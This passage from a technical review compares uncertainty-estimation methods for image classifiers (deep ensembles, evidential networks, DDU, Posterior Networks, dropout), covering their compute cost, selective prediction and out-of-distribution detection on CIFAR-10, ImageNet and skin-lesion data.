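The ImageNet result also seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues' finding that calibration got worse for every method as corruption increased, but both can be correct. Their tests went up to the highest level of corruption, and a network that stays calibrated under slight blurring may still be badly overconfident in thick fog.

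### What the extra networks cost

In the 2026 benchmark, training a single model on ImageNet took about 3 hours on one GPU, and training an ensemble took about 25. On CIFAR-10, a single model took 30 minutes and an ensemble took 5 hours. The ensemble also needs ten forward passes for every prediction, while EDL, DDU and Posterior Networks need one.

Some single-network methods still need a lot of computation to make a prediction. Hofman and colleagues ran dropout 100 times per prediction, ten times as many passes as the ensemble, and got an ImageNet selective prediction score of 0.921 and a far-OOD AUROC of 0.780. This was slightly worse than the plain network on the first measure and the same on the second. A credal method built from ten Bayesian networks used 200 passes and scored 0.934 and 0.823, about the same as the ensemble.

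Sharing weights between ensemble members saves computation but loses the benefit of ensembling. BatchEnsemble, which gives each member its own small rescaling of one set of weights, scored 0.912 and 0.761 on ImageNet, below the plain network on both. An ensemble of ten output layers on one shared network scored 0.902 and 0.733. On CIFAR-10, its mutual information was no better than guessing at detecting OOD images, probably because members with the same features make similar predictions.

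Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki used a much larger ensemble, with 50 networks, to classify skin lesions. They set each method's threshold on held-out images, aiming for an error rate of 10% on the cases it kept. The table shows the results on 1,002 test images:

| Method | Images kept | Accuracy on those kept | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 701 | 89.9% | 630 |
| EDL, expected cross-entropy | 634 | 91.3% | 579 |
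| EDL, exponential output | 559 | 91.4% | 511 |

The ensemble handled more cases but required 50 training runs. Single softmax networks are missing from this table, but the same paper has results for 50 of them on a medical dataset, probably the same one. At the same target error rate, they kept between 56% and 69% of the images, depending on the random start. The two evidential networks, at 56% and 63%, are within that range. The ensemble, at 70%, did about as well as the best single network. Nobody knows in advance which random start will do well, so much of the benefit of the extra networks is protection from a bad one.

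A user deciding between one network and an ensemble of ten would also want results for ensembles of three or five. The 2026 benchmark doesn't include these, but Ovadia and colleagues found that the first five members provide most of the benefit.

### Why small images are a poor guide to ImageNet

In the 2024 benchmark, CIFAR-10 rankings often failed to carry over to ImageNet, partly because the methods scored so close together on CIFAR-10. Every method in the main table had an average selective prediction error between 0.3% and 1.3% on that dataset, so a slightly better training recipe can change the order.

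The number of classes also matters, especially for EDL. As with a language model's vocabulary, a confident prediction takes far more evidence when there are more classes. A probability of 0.9 requires 80 units for CIFAR-10 and 8,990 for ImageNet. The training signal also starts much weaker. When a network has no evidence, adding one unit for the correct class lowers the expected squared error by 0.16 with ten classes and by 0.002 with 1,000. This adds to the vanishing gradients at low evidence that Pandey and colleagues described.

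Posterior Networks have a different difficulty. In the 2026 benchmark, the encoder compressed each image to 6 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 16 for ImageNet. For ImageNet, the encoder therefore has to use just 16 numbers to separate 1,000 classes and also preserve whatever distinguishes unfamiliar images from all of them.

DDU fits one Gaussian per class to the features of the training images. On CIFAR-10 it has about 4,500 images per class to estimate how 512 features vary together. On ImageNet it has about 1,280 images per class, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. With fewer images than features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the density is undefined unless one regularises the matrix. The estimate then depends partly on the regularisation, which may be why DDU did so much worse on near-OOD images, where small differences in density matter most.

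A deep ensemble avoids these problems because each member is an ordinary classifier trained with an ordinary loss. It outperformed the plain network in far-OOD detection by 0.016 on CIFAR-10 and 0.041 on ImageNet.
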